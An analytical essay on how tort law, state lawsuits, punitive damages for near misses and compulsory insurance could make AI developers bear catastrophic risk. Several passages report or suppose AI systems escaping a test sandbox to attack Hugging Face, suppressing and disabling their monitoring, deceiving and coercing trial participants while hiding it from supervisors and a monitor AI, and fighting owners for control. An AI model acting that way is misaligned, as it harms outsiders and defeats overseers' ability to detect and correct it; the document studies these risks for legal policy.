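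To sue for negligence, Hugging Face would have to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Better monitoring is a stronger candidate than finding the flaw in the package service, since nobody knew about that flaw. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If all this is right, jurors could conclude that somebody should have been monitoring the sandbox without knowing how to build a perfect one.

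The earlier escapes would also help show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, so it would not matter that OpenAI never expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. California also alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and broke its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations.

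Hugging Face would also have to prove that better monitoring would have stopped the agents in time. That depends on when an alarm would have sounded and how quickly engineers could have ended the test, and OpenAI owns the logs that could be used to determine both.

### Tracing harm to a model

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models attacked Hugging Face. Most fraud victims have no such admission to rely on.

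Conversations with chatbots leave a better record. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the log contains the schedule and she followed it, the link between the advice and her death is fairly direct. The link is less direct for a Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

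Suicide can have many causes, so a developer sued over one can blame something other than its chatbot. This may be why Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies, emphasised Mathias Habib's medical history when it announced a suit over his death in October. Habib was 15 and had talked to ChatGPT about philosophy over three months. The group says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. People who were already ill may be more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, but their families will find it harder to rule out other causes.

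### When a user does the damage

Developers have a further defence when someone else uses their model to commit a crime. Courts now tend to find that a third party's misuse breaks the causal link if the defendant could not have foreseen it. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

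AI companies have weakened this defence by publicly warning about misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts will therefore hear claims over missing safeguards, but they expect some to refuse. They compare AI with guns. Some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because judges thought such liability would be bad for society or difficult to administer. States have reached different conclusions about gun makers' liability and could do the same for AI developers.

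One murder-suicide has led to separate suits on behalf of the user and his victim. A former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit brought partly by Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried to end that suit and failed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate had sued OpenAI about three weeks earlier in a California state court, which later joined that case with a dozen others. Because Adams was not the user, the harm in her estate's case is closer to the kind of externality that liability is meant to correct.

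Whether software counts as a product may matter less than the debate suggests. In the case against Meta and YouTube, the court would not extend product liability to social media, but the plaintiff still won on negligence. Product liability would help most where a plaintiff can show a defect but not carelessness.

### The main cases

So far, families have brought most of the tort claims, while states and nonprofits have relied mainly on consumer and competition law.

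| Case | Kind of law | Precaution said to be missing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Tort | Warnings and a safer design | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Tort, including product liability | Breaking off dangerous conversations | Pending, with similar suits |
| Eight states' separate suits against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | Mainly consumer protection and privacy | Stronger guardrails, more safety testing and better age checks | Pending |
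| Nonprofits' suit against five developers, 12 November 2026 | Unfair competition | A reliable way to control the models | Pending |
| *California v. OpenAI*, 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | A secure test environment and proper monitoring | Pending |

Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about defective design and missing warnings go ahead. This early ruling addressed whether she had a case to argue, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

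The Raine family sued OpenAI over the death of a 16-year-old. They allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that OpenAI's efforts to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety protocols. When Mondaq reviewed the case, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. As of 1 December, families suing OpenAI over deaths did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

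The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about its testing of autonomous agents. Counting Florida's June suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel and could reach conflicting answers.

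A state that sues over deception generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it avoids the causation problem that the families face. But civil penalties usually depend on the number of violations, so they may be far higher or lower than the harm, which makes them a poor guide to how much a developer should spend on precautions. A company can also stop deceiving people by promising less, without making its models any safer.

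California's public nuisance claim is closer to tort law, but the state wants to stop a danger to the public rather than compensate a victim. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants court orders, penalties, and any profits OpenAI made from what he considers its risky practices. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in.

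### Orders that turn judges into regulators

In Weil's argument, the main advantage of liability is that a jury can award damages and leave the choice of precautions to the developer. But in several of the new suits, plaintiffs ask judges to order developers to change their practices. A judge who does so has to specify what the developer must do, which requires the kind of knowledge that Weil thinks regulators lack.

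The eight states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as alignment and how to test for it. Florida made a more practical request in September, when it asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That would leave most of the technical judgment to the overseer.

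The nonprofits want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they argue that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". A judge could grant this request without designing a safeguard. But the request comes close to the global ban that Weil considers the only rule that would ensure safety, and a single California judge seems unlikely to grant it. The nonprofits may also have trouble showing that they can sue, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves.

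Judges can handle these claims more easily when the necessary step is obvious. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, would use it to plan threats. Within about a week a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his suspended account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was easy to check and did not require anyone to understand how the model works.

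### Slow cases and private settlements

Claims for damages usually take much longer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after the plaintiff files. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination should save time later by letting one judge handle the common questions. But the cases centre on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so any verdict will concern a system several generations old.

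The slowness of litigation matters less if the principle in a verdict carries over to newer models. A ruling that a developer must make its models end certain conversations would still apply to later models, whereas a ruling about one model's filters might be out of date before the appeal.

Most viable tort claims also settle before judgment. Garcia settled about 15 months after she sued. The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, ABC 17 News reported. A settlement still costs the developer money, so developers still have a financial incentive to take care. But other developers do not learn how much a similar death would cost them or which precautions would have protected them in court.

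Developers may also respond to a lawsuit well before it ends. After Florida filed its September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said that training of the company's most capable models was on hold until it had added more safeguards. The request was still pending in mid-November. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the break-in.

### What discovery has taught outsiders

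Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. It could give courts information that voluntary testing bodies such as the British institute cannot demand. A plaintiff could ask for training records, staff messages and the results of safety tests that the developer never published. But if the case settles early or a judge keeps the documents confidential, people outside the case may never see this evidence.

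The clearest disclosure so far comes from lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27 in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. In early December a judge ordered the public release of the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential, but the judge removed most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

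Chat logs can help show whether a crime was foreseeable and how the model responded, but they reveal much less about why it responded that way or what OpenAI's safety staff had recommended.

California tried to get broader information before it sued. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. California also says it received little in response to its subpoenas beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to enforce its requests for documents.

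Much of what the public knows about these dangers still comes from the companies' own disclosures. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself. California's complaint cites that report, and the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in. Suits that quote such admissions may make developers less candid, as Schwarcz and Wolff would expect.

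### What courts cannot reach

Some harms are spread so widely that no one person has much reason to sue. The eight states complain that ChatGPT damages users' critical thinking, but an individual would struggle to prove that injury or its monetary value. Consumer law partly solves this problem by letting a state act for everybody. It does not help much with misinformation or election interference, which harm public life and may not involve a deceived customer.

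Other harms result from a long chain of decisions, as in Weil's example of a Meta release that leads OpenAI to hurry. Weil thinks making the first developer pay for such harms would be both inappropriate and impractical.

Governments are difficult to sue because the law often gives them immunity. Weil adds that waiving immunity might not make a government more careful, since officials respond more to political pressure than to damages paid from public funds. Liability would therefore do little to control how police forces or armies use AI. It would also have much less influence over developers if a government nationalised them.

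An American injured by a foreign developer's model could win a judgment in a US court and still be unable to collect if the developer has no assets in the country. The Habib family, who live in Lebanon, and the Tumbler Ridge families, who are suing from Canada, can take OpenAI to court in California, where it has its headquarters and plenty of assets. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. Until such treaties exist, strict American liability could put domestic developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that American courts cannot make pay.

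## What if the harm is larger than a developer can pay?

An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, even OpenAI, which has plenty of assets for a court to reach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that bioterrorism and other large-scale catastrophes could do hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars of damage. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company can't lose more than it has, so once the potential damage exceeds its assets, liability for even greater damage doesn't make it more careful.

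### One twentieth of the harm

Suppose a developer with $50 billion to lose is considering a release that has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer could pay only a twentieth of the damages, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that halved the risk would save society $1 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would turn it down if it cost $60 million.

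Liability gives a developer even less reason to take precautions that would make a catastrophe smaller. A safeguard that limited the damage to $100 billion would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm, but the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it, because the company would go bankrupt either way.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which is why Shavell's formula counts the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental liability. He also notes an opposing effect. If the developer spends $1 billion on safety and the catastrophe happens anyway, it has only $49 billion left to compensate the victims, so the victims have in effect paid the $1 billion. This makes safety noticeably cheaper for the company when an accident is likely, but at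 a 0.2 per cent chance the expected saving is only $2 million.

### What the leading developers have to lose

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, but many start-ups probably could not. Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money.

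Anthropic could now pay $20 billion without difficulty. It had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing in November (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The listing and a private placement together raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), so Anthropic should have roughly $250 billion. That is five times as much as the developer in the example has, but only a quarter of $1 trillion. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers might compete with victims for the money.

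Market value may be a better measure of what the owners fear losing. On paper, Anthropic's shareholders have more than $1 trillion at stake, which should make them take even a $1 trillion harm seriously. But victims could not collect nearly that much, because the valuation rests on future profits that investors would stop expecting after a catastrophe. The harm could also be much larger than $1 trillion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, a figure Filan used on AXRP, so a million deaths would be a $10 trillion harm. Tort awards for deaths tend to be somewhat lower, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

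Trout was surprised to conclude that other problems, including the race for market share and founders' optimism, distort developers' choices at least as much as limited assets do. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is plausible for $20 billion, but it is little guide to how limited assets affect developers' choices when the harm could be 50 or 500 times as large.

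### Charging for what nearly happened

One response is to cap liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear plants, but a company then has no reason to care about harm above the cap. Weil wants developers to pay for the largest risks while they still can. In his full paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes harm its developer can pay for, but in a way that shows it could easily have caused far more, the jury should compensate the victims and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. He calls these near-miss cases.

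Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 people ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. They sue and win $10 million in compensation.

The jury then considers what else the system might have done. The people who deployed it presumably thought it was honest, so they could not have known that it would reveal its dishonesty in a drug trial instead of waiting for a chance to do something worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which the jury awards as punitive damages. Each patient gets $20 million on top of the $100,000.

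The jury also has to know which harms count as too large to pay for. Weil's paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, although he told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Under that threshold, a developer with $50 billion could not pay for a $200 billion disaster, but no jury would add punitive damages for the risk of one because the harm would be below $1 trillion. Weil would now start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had more cover.

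### How the formula divides the money

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the formula from his paper for one plaintiff's share, *S*:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. *CP* is the harm to this plaintiff, and *CT* is the total payable harm. *EP* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *EP* is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury would reduce the risk by 10 per cent. *EA* is the average of this measure across all payable harms.

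In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, each patient suffered a hundredth of the harm, and the last fraction is 1 because all the injuries are alike, so each patient gets $20 million in punitive damages. Suppose the same system also overcharged 100 hospitals by $100,000 each through arithmetic errors, and that fixing those errors would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The total payable harm doubles, but the patients' injuries now have twice the average connection to the catastrophe, so each patient still gets $20 million. The hospitals get no punitive damages.

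Because the formula divides by the average, these weights affect only how the plaintiffs share the money. If the drug trial were the only harm the developer could pay for, the last fraction would still be 1 and the developer would still owe $2 billion, even if preventing that harm would barely reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### A near miss that might not happen

The drug trial could also have gone smoothly. Suppose that when the developer deployed the system, there was only a 10 per cent chance of this or any other near miss. If the award were $2 billion, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make it bear the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion. Shavell's correction for harm that victims can't trace works the same way.

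Weil's formula can produce either figure. He defines *CT* as the total *expected* payable harm, which for a 10 per cent chance of $10 million is $1 million. But he also says a jury would find *CT* by estimating how much harm the system has "actually done", which is $10 million.

| Meaning of *CT* | *CT* | Award per patient | Total award | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $10m | $20m | $2bn | $200m |
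| Harm expected at deployment | $1m | $200m | $20bn | $2bn |

Weil's definition gives the developer the right incentive. His shortcut, which matches the figures in his clinical-trial example, makes that incentive a tenth of what it should be. But the shortcut is much easier for a jury, because adding up medical bills is routine and estimating how likely a drug trial was to go wrong in this way is not.

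The choice also affects what a developer gains by hiding a problem. Suppose the developer could reduce the chance of a near miss to 5 per cent without making the catastrophe less likely. Under the definition, the award would double to $40 billion, so the developer would still expect to pay $2 billion. Under the shortcut, the award would stay at $2 billion, so the expected payment would fall from $200 million to $100 million.

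### When the award is too large as well

Even $2 billion would be an unusual award. Galasso and Luo, two economists, cite a count of one hundred American cases with punitive damages of at least $100 million by the end of 2008. A developer with $50 billion could pay an award of $20 billion. But if the chance of a near miss were 4 per cent, the right award would be the full $50 billion, and at 1 per cent it would be $200 billion.

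Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, *h* its cost, *m* the chance of a payable near miss and *y* what the developer can pay. The right award is *ph/m*, and the developer can pay it only if

*m/p ≥ h/y*

Punitive damages can make up for a developer's limited assets only where smaller accidents are much more common than disasters. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm and the developer has $50 billion in assets, a near miss must be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the developer has $250 billion, a near miss needs to be only four times as likely.

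Damages would be easier to pay if they were spread over several near misses. If the developer expected ten drug trials to go wrong, each award would need to be only $200 million. Filan suggested to Weil that ten cases would also be much better than one because individual juries' errors would partly cancel out.

Even when a near miss is certain to happen, damages for the risk of extinction can be more than a developer can pay. Weil would charge a developer that took a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction one millionth of the value of the lives that would be lost. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, at $10 million each, the developer would owe $80 billion. Weil accepts that some awards would be too big to collect, for example if a system turned out to have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

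### What the law allows

Weil's proposal conflicts with the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. On AXRP, he described such conduct as something that even "a normal unreasonable person" would not do. A developer that ran all the usual tests on its drug-trial system would probably not count as malicious or reckless. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), a summary of his paper, he adds that courts cannot relax this requirement for AI alone. A state court that dropped it would also drop it for car crashes.

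The size of the award raises a constitutional problem. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and correcting for a 10 per cent chance of a near miss would raise that to 2,000 times. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

Weil also says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that did not materialise. Courts normally use them when a defendant has done a lot of harm but few victims are likely to sue successfully. The closest case is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages. Several justices pointed to the millions of dollars that the defendant's scheme could have cost its intended victim. That helps Weil a little, but the defendant had acted in bad faith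 and the intended victim was suing. Weil's patients, by contrast, would collect damages for a catastrophe that could have harmed anybody.

A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute, for AI alone. Weil thinks a statute would ease the constitutional problem because developers would have fair notice of what they might owe, though a court could still object to the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. He told AXRP that "you should not expect this change to happen from courts", which had already ignored a similar proposal from Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky. Legislation would also come sooner, because a court can announce a new rule only when somebody brings it a suitable case, and by then developers may have released much more dangerous systems.

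### Where the 0.2 per cent comes from

Weil would have experts base the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10 per cent and 2 per cent, the risk from that route would be 0.2 per cent. The total for all routes would be a minimum, because the experts would probably miss some. It would also be very uncertain. If the estimates of both chances could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $20 million to $200 billion.

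The jury would also have to set aside some of what it had learned. Weil wants it to use the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time of deployment. He writes that the failed drug trial can help experts choose which routes to examine, but should not change their estimate of how likely each route was. This weakens his argument that juries are better placed than regulators, because the jury must judge what the developer should have known beforehand.

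Weil is not very worried about inaccurate juries. Developers respond to the damages they expect, so juries only need to be roughly right on average. But being right on average is not enough when some awards are too large to collect. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and one jury in ten awards $200 billion while the others award nothing. The average is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 billion.

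In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects developers to respond to such unpredictable awards by hiring better lawyers. He proposes that the government charge a fee before each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy if most of the others are honest too. A developer that created a $2 billion risk would pay $2 billion at the start, whether or not a near miss happened. However, the experts would have to estimate a model's risk before it was trained.

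### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a scheme that does not ask juries for probabilities. Hanson's *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners notice nothing wrong until they can no longer control it. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would make the owners strictly liable for damages of

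*D = (M + H) × F^n*

where *H* is the harm to the victims and lawmakers choose *M* and *F* in advance. The exponent *n* is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

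In the clinical trial, *H* is $10 million. If *M* were also $10 million and *F* were 10, the two clearest conditions, agency and deception, would produce damages of $2 billion, the same as Weil's figure. If the jury also found the monitoring negligent, the total would rise to $20 billion, and a fourth condition would raise it to $200 billion.

Hanson wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if foom is likely and little harm if it is not, so that people who disagree about the risk could still agree on the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more worried about foom than Hanson, said he "could see it actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *foom liability*, the writer first took the idea for a near-total ban on highly capable AI and then came to prefer it to any likely pause.

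Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide whether a "sorta kinda self-improving" system met the condition, and in the example above that decision would change the damages tenfold. He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. Hanson's formula leaves out how bad the catastrophe could have been, so a system that might have released a pathogen could cost its owner no more than one that might have emptied some bank accounts. The formula mainly moves the guesswork from the jury to the lawmakers who set *M* and *F*, though Weil would accept a fixed formula in a statute if somebody found one that tracked the risk well enough.

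Both schemes could pay victims far more than they lost, which would give victims a strong reason to sue. Hanson later suggested that some of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient".

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil concedes that his remedy would fail unless developers believed that a near miss, an accident whose damages they could pay, was likely to come before a catastrophe. The near misses don't have to happen, and none would if the threat of liability worked perfectly.

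Filan worried that a very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will have narrow goals that being caught afterwards doesn't interfere with, as in the drug trial. Others may try to seize computers or money and fail. A system might also act too early because it expects its developer to change its goals if it waits. The Hugging Face break-in makes this more plausible. Seven months earlier, Trout had given a very similar accident as an example of a catastrophic risk, in which a model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

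But smaller accidents may be less likely to expose the risks of later models than those of today's. If a more capable system had a 0.4 per cent chance of a near miss whose harm the developer could pay for, and a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the right award for the near miss would be $500 billion. Weil admits he does not know how often catastrophic risks will come with smaller accidents, and says other policies would have to deal with the risks that don't.

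He also worries that developers might prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the $50 billion developer trained its system never to deceive patients, but the system remained just as likely to deceive people when more was at stake. If this cut the chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the right award would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion. Since the developer could pay only $50 billion, its expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $500 million, even though the catastrophe would be no less likely.

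In a comment on his summary, Weil answers that this is why the formula should give heavy weight to how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. In the published formula, however, that weight only affects how a fixed total is divided among the plaintiffs. If he changed it so that a weak connection between the two harms reduced the total, the developer would gain less by hiding warning signs, but it would also pay for less of the risk. For developers that expect no near misses, Weil relies on compulsory insurance, because an insurer charges its premium before anything has gone wrong.

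## Can insurers supply the knowledge that regulators lack?

Under Weil's insurance proposal, a developer would have to buy liability cover before deploying a potentially dangerous system, and the required amount would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. The developer could deploy the system only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or persuaded its investors to put up enough capital to do without one. An insurer would have to decide whether to risk its own money on the system, so no official would have to decide whether it was safe.

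The proposal depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier models that insurance would probably not work without liability. A developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes has no liability to insure, so an insurer would have no claims to prevent.

### How an insurer would examine a developer

An insurer starts with underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a customer and on what terms. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil suggests basing a developer's premium on what an insurer can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used to train a model, its results in safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would charge more when the evidence was unclear, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

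The policy would cover the whole company for a year. Ordinary model updates would not affect it, but the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model for anyone to download, or found that a model could do more than the original tests had shown. The insurer could also monitor the developer during the year and make cover conditional on particular safeguards.

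Insurers may also pay for safety research, because they profit when claims fall. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. He contrasts it with recent proposals to let AI developers choose and pay a private certifier. A certifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas an insurer that is lenient has to pay the resulting claims.

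Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $30 million. Without insurance, the precaution saves it $50 million in expected damages, so it goes ahead. With full insurance, it saves only what the insurer takes off the premium. An insurer that noticed the precaution could take off $50 million, but one that based premiums on revenue would take off nothing, and the developer would no longer have a financial reason to take the precaution. Weil wants developers to keep paying part of each loss, which would reduce the problem. Still, if a developer can afford to pay for its own accidents, badly priced insurance could make it less careful than it would be with no insurance.

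### A second opinion on the risk

Insurance looks more useful for an overoptimistic developer like G. G put the chance of a $10 billion accident at 0.01 per cent when it was 1 per cent, and therefore went ahead with a release worth $60 million. Compulsory insurance would make G pay according to someone else's estimate of the risk. Suppose an insurer judges the risk correctly, charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, and pays before G does.

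| Required cover | Premium | Damages G expects to pay itself | Total cost to G | Does G release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1m | $1m | Yes |
| $2bn | $20m | $0.8m | $20.8m | Yes |
| $5bn | $50m | $0.5m | $50.5m | Yes |
| $10bn | $100m | $0 | $100m | No |

G decides not to release its model once the required insurance cover reaches about $6 billion. Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the required amount, along with rules to keep insurers solvent. He says this wouldn't call for expert judgment about which models are safe. But officials would need a fair idea of how much damage each dangerous capability could do. If they required only $2 billion in this example, G would release its model anyway. Estimating the damage is still easier than working out how to build a safe sandbox.

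Letting companies self-insure is a bigger weakness. When Weil proposed this in 2024, few AI start-ups could have self-insured against large risks. Anthropic could now meet most plausible requirements from its own funds. If it did, no outsider would have to assess its models.

G could also look for the insurer with the lowest estimate. Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little loses money. That works for common accidents, but with a 1 per cent risk an insurer could undercharge for dozens of releases before it had to pay a claim. Trout adds that insurers entering a new market may charge too little on purpose, to win customers and gather data on losses. He would prefer a single specialised insurer.

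### When insurance reduces harm

Trout argues that whether insurance makes a company safer depends on how careful the company already was. If customers and lawsuits already keep it careful, insurance mainly adds moral hazard. If it is overconfident or racing its competitors, an insurer that doesn't share those problems may make it more careful. Trout therefore expects insurance to do the most good for rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders, and much less for defective products, because customers can punish the seller themselves.

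Research on pollution insurance roughly fits this pattern. According to Trout, insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made them more careful. One study he cites, by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, is on underground fuel tanks, which are relatively easy to insure because there are many similar ones and engineers understand why they leak. Frontier models are harder to insure because there are few similar ones and engineers don't understand why they fail.

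The insurer also needs a reason to do the work. Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. One is a broad requirement that many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would then spread their attention across many small policies, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and work out what to charge only as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so provide no independent check.

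Trout prefers a requirement that applies only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not count. Because an insurer could lose so much on so few customers, it would have to study how an accident might happen before any claims came in.

An insurer's incentive to improve safety depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer that follows normal industry practice will usually escape liability. An insurer covering the whole industry would therefore want to bring the worst developers up to the usual standard, but might lose money if it raised that standard. So insurance does not make up for negligence law's failure to reward the search for new safety measures. Strict liability removes the insurer's reason not to raise the standard, because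 the insurer pays whether or not the developer followed normal practice.

### Nuclear insurers and the Price-Anderson Act

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the mid-1950s American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and capped the industry's liability. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the money now comes in layers:

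| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The pool of private insurers that covers the site | $500m |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158m per reactor, $15bn in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9m per reactor, $750m in total |

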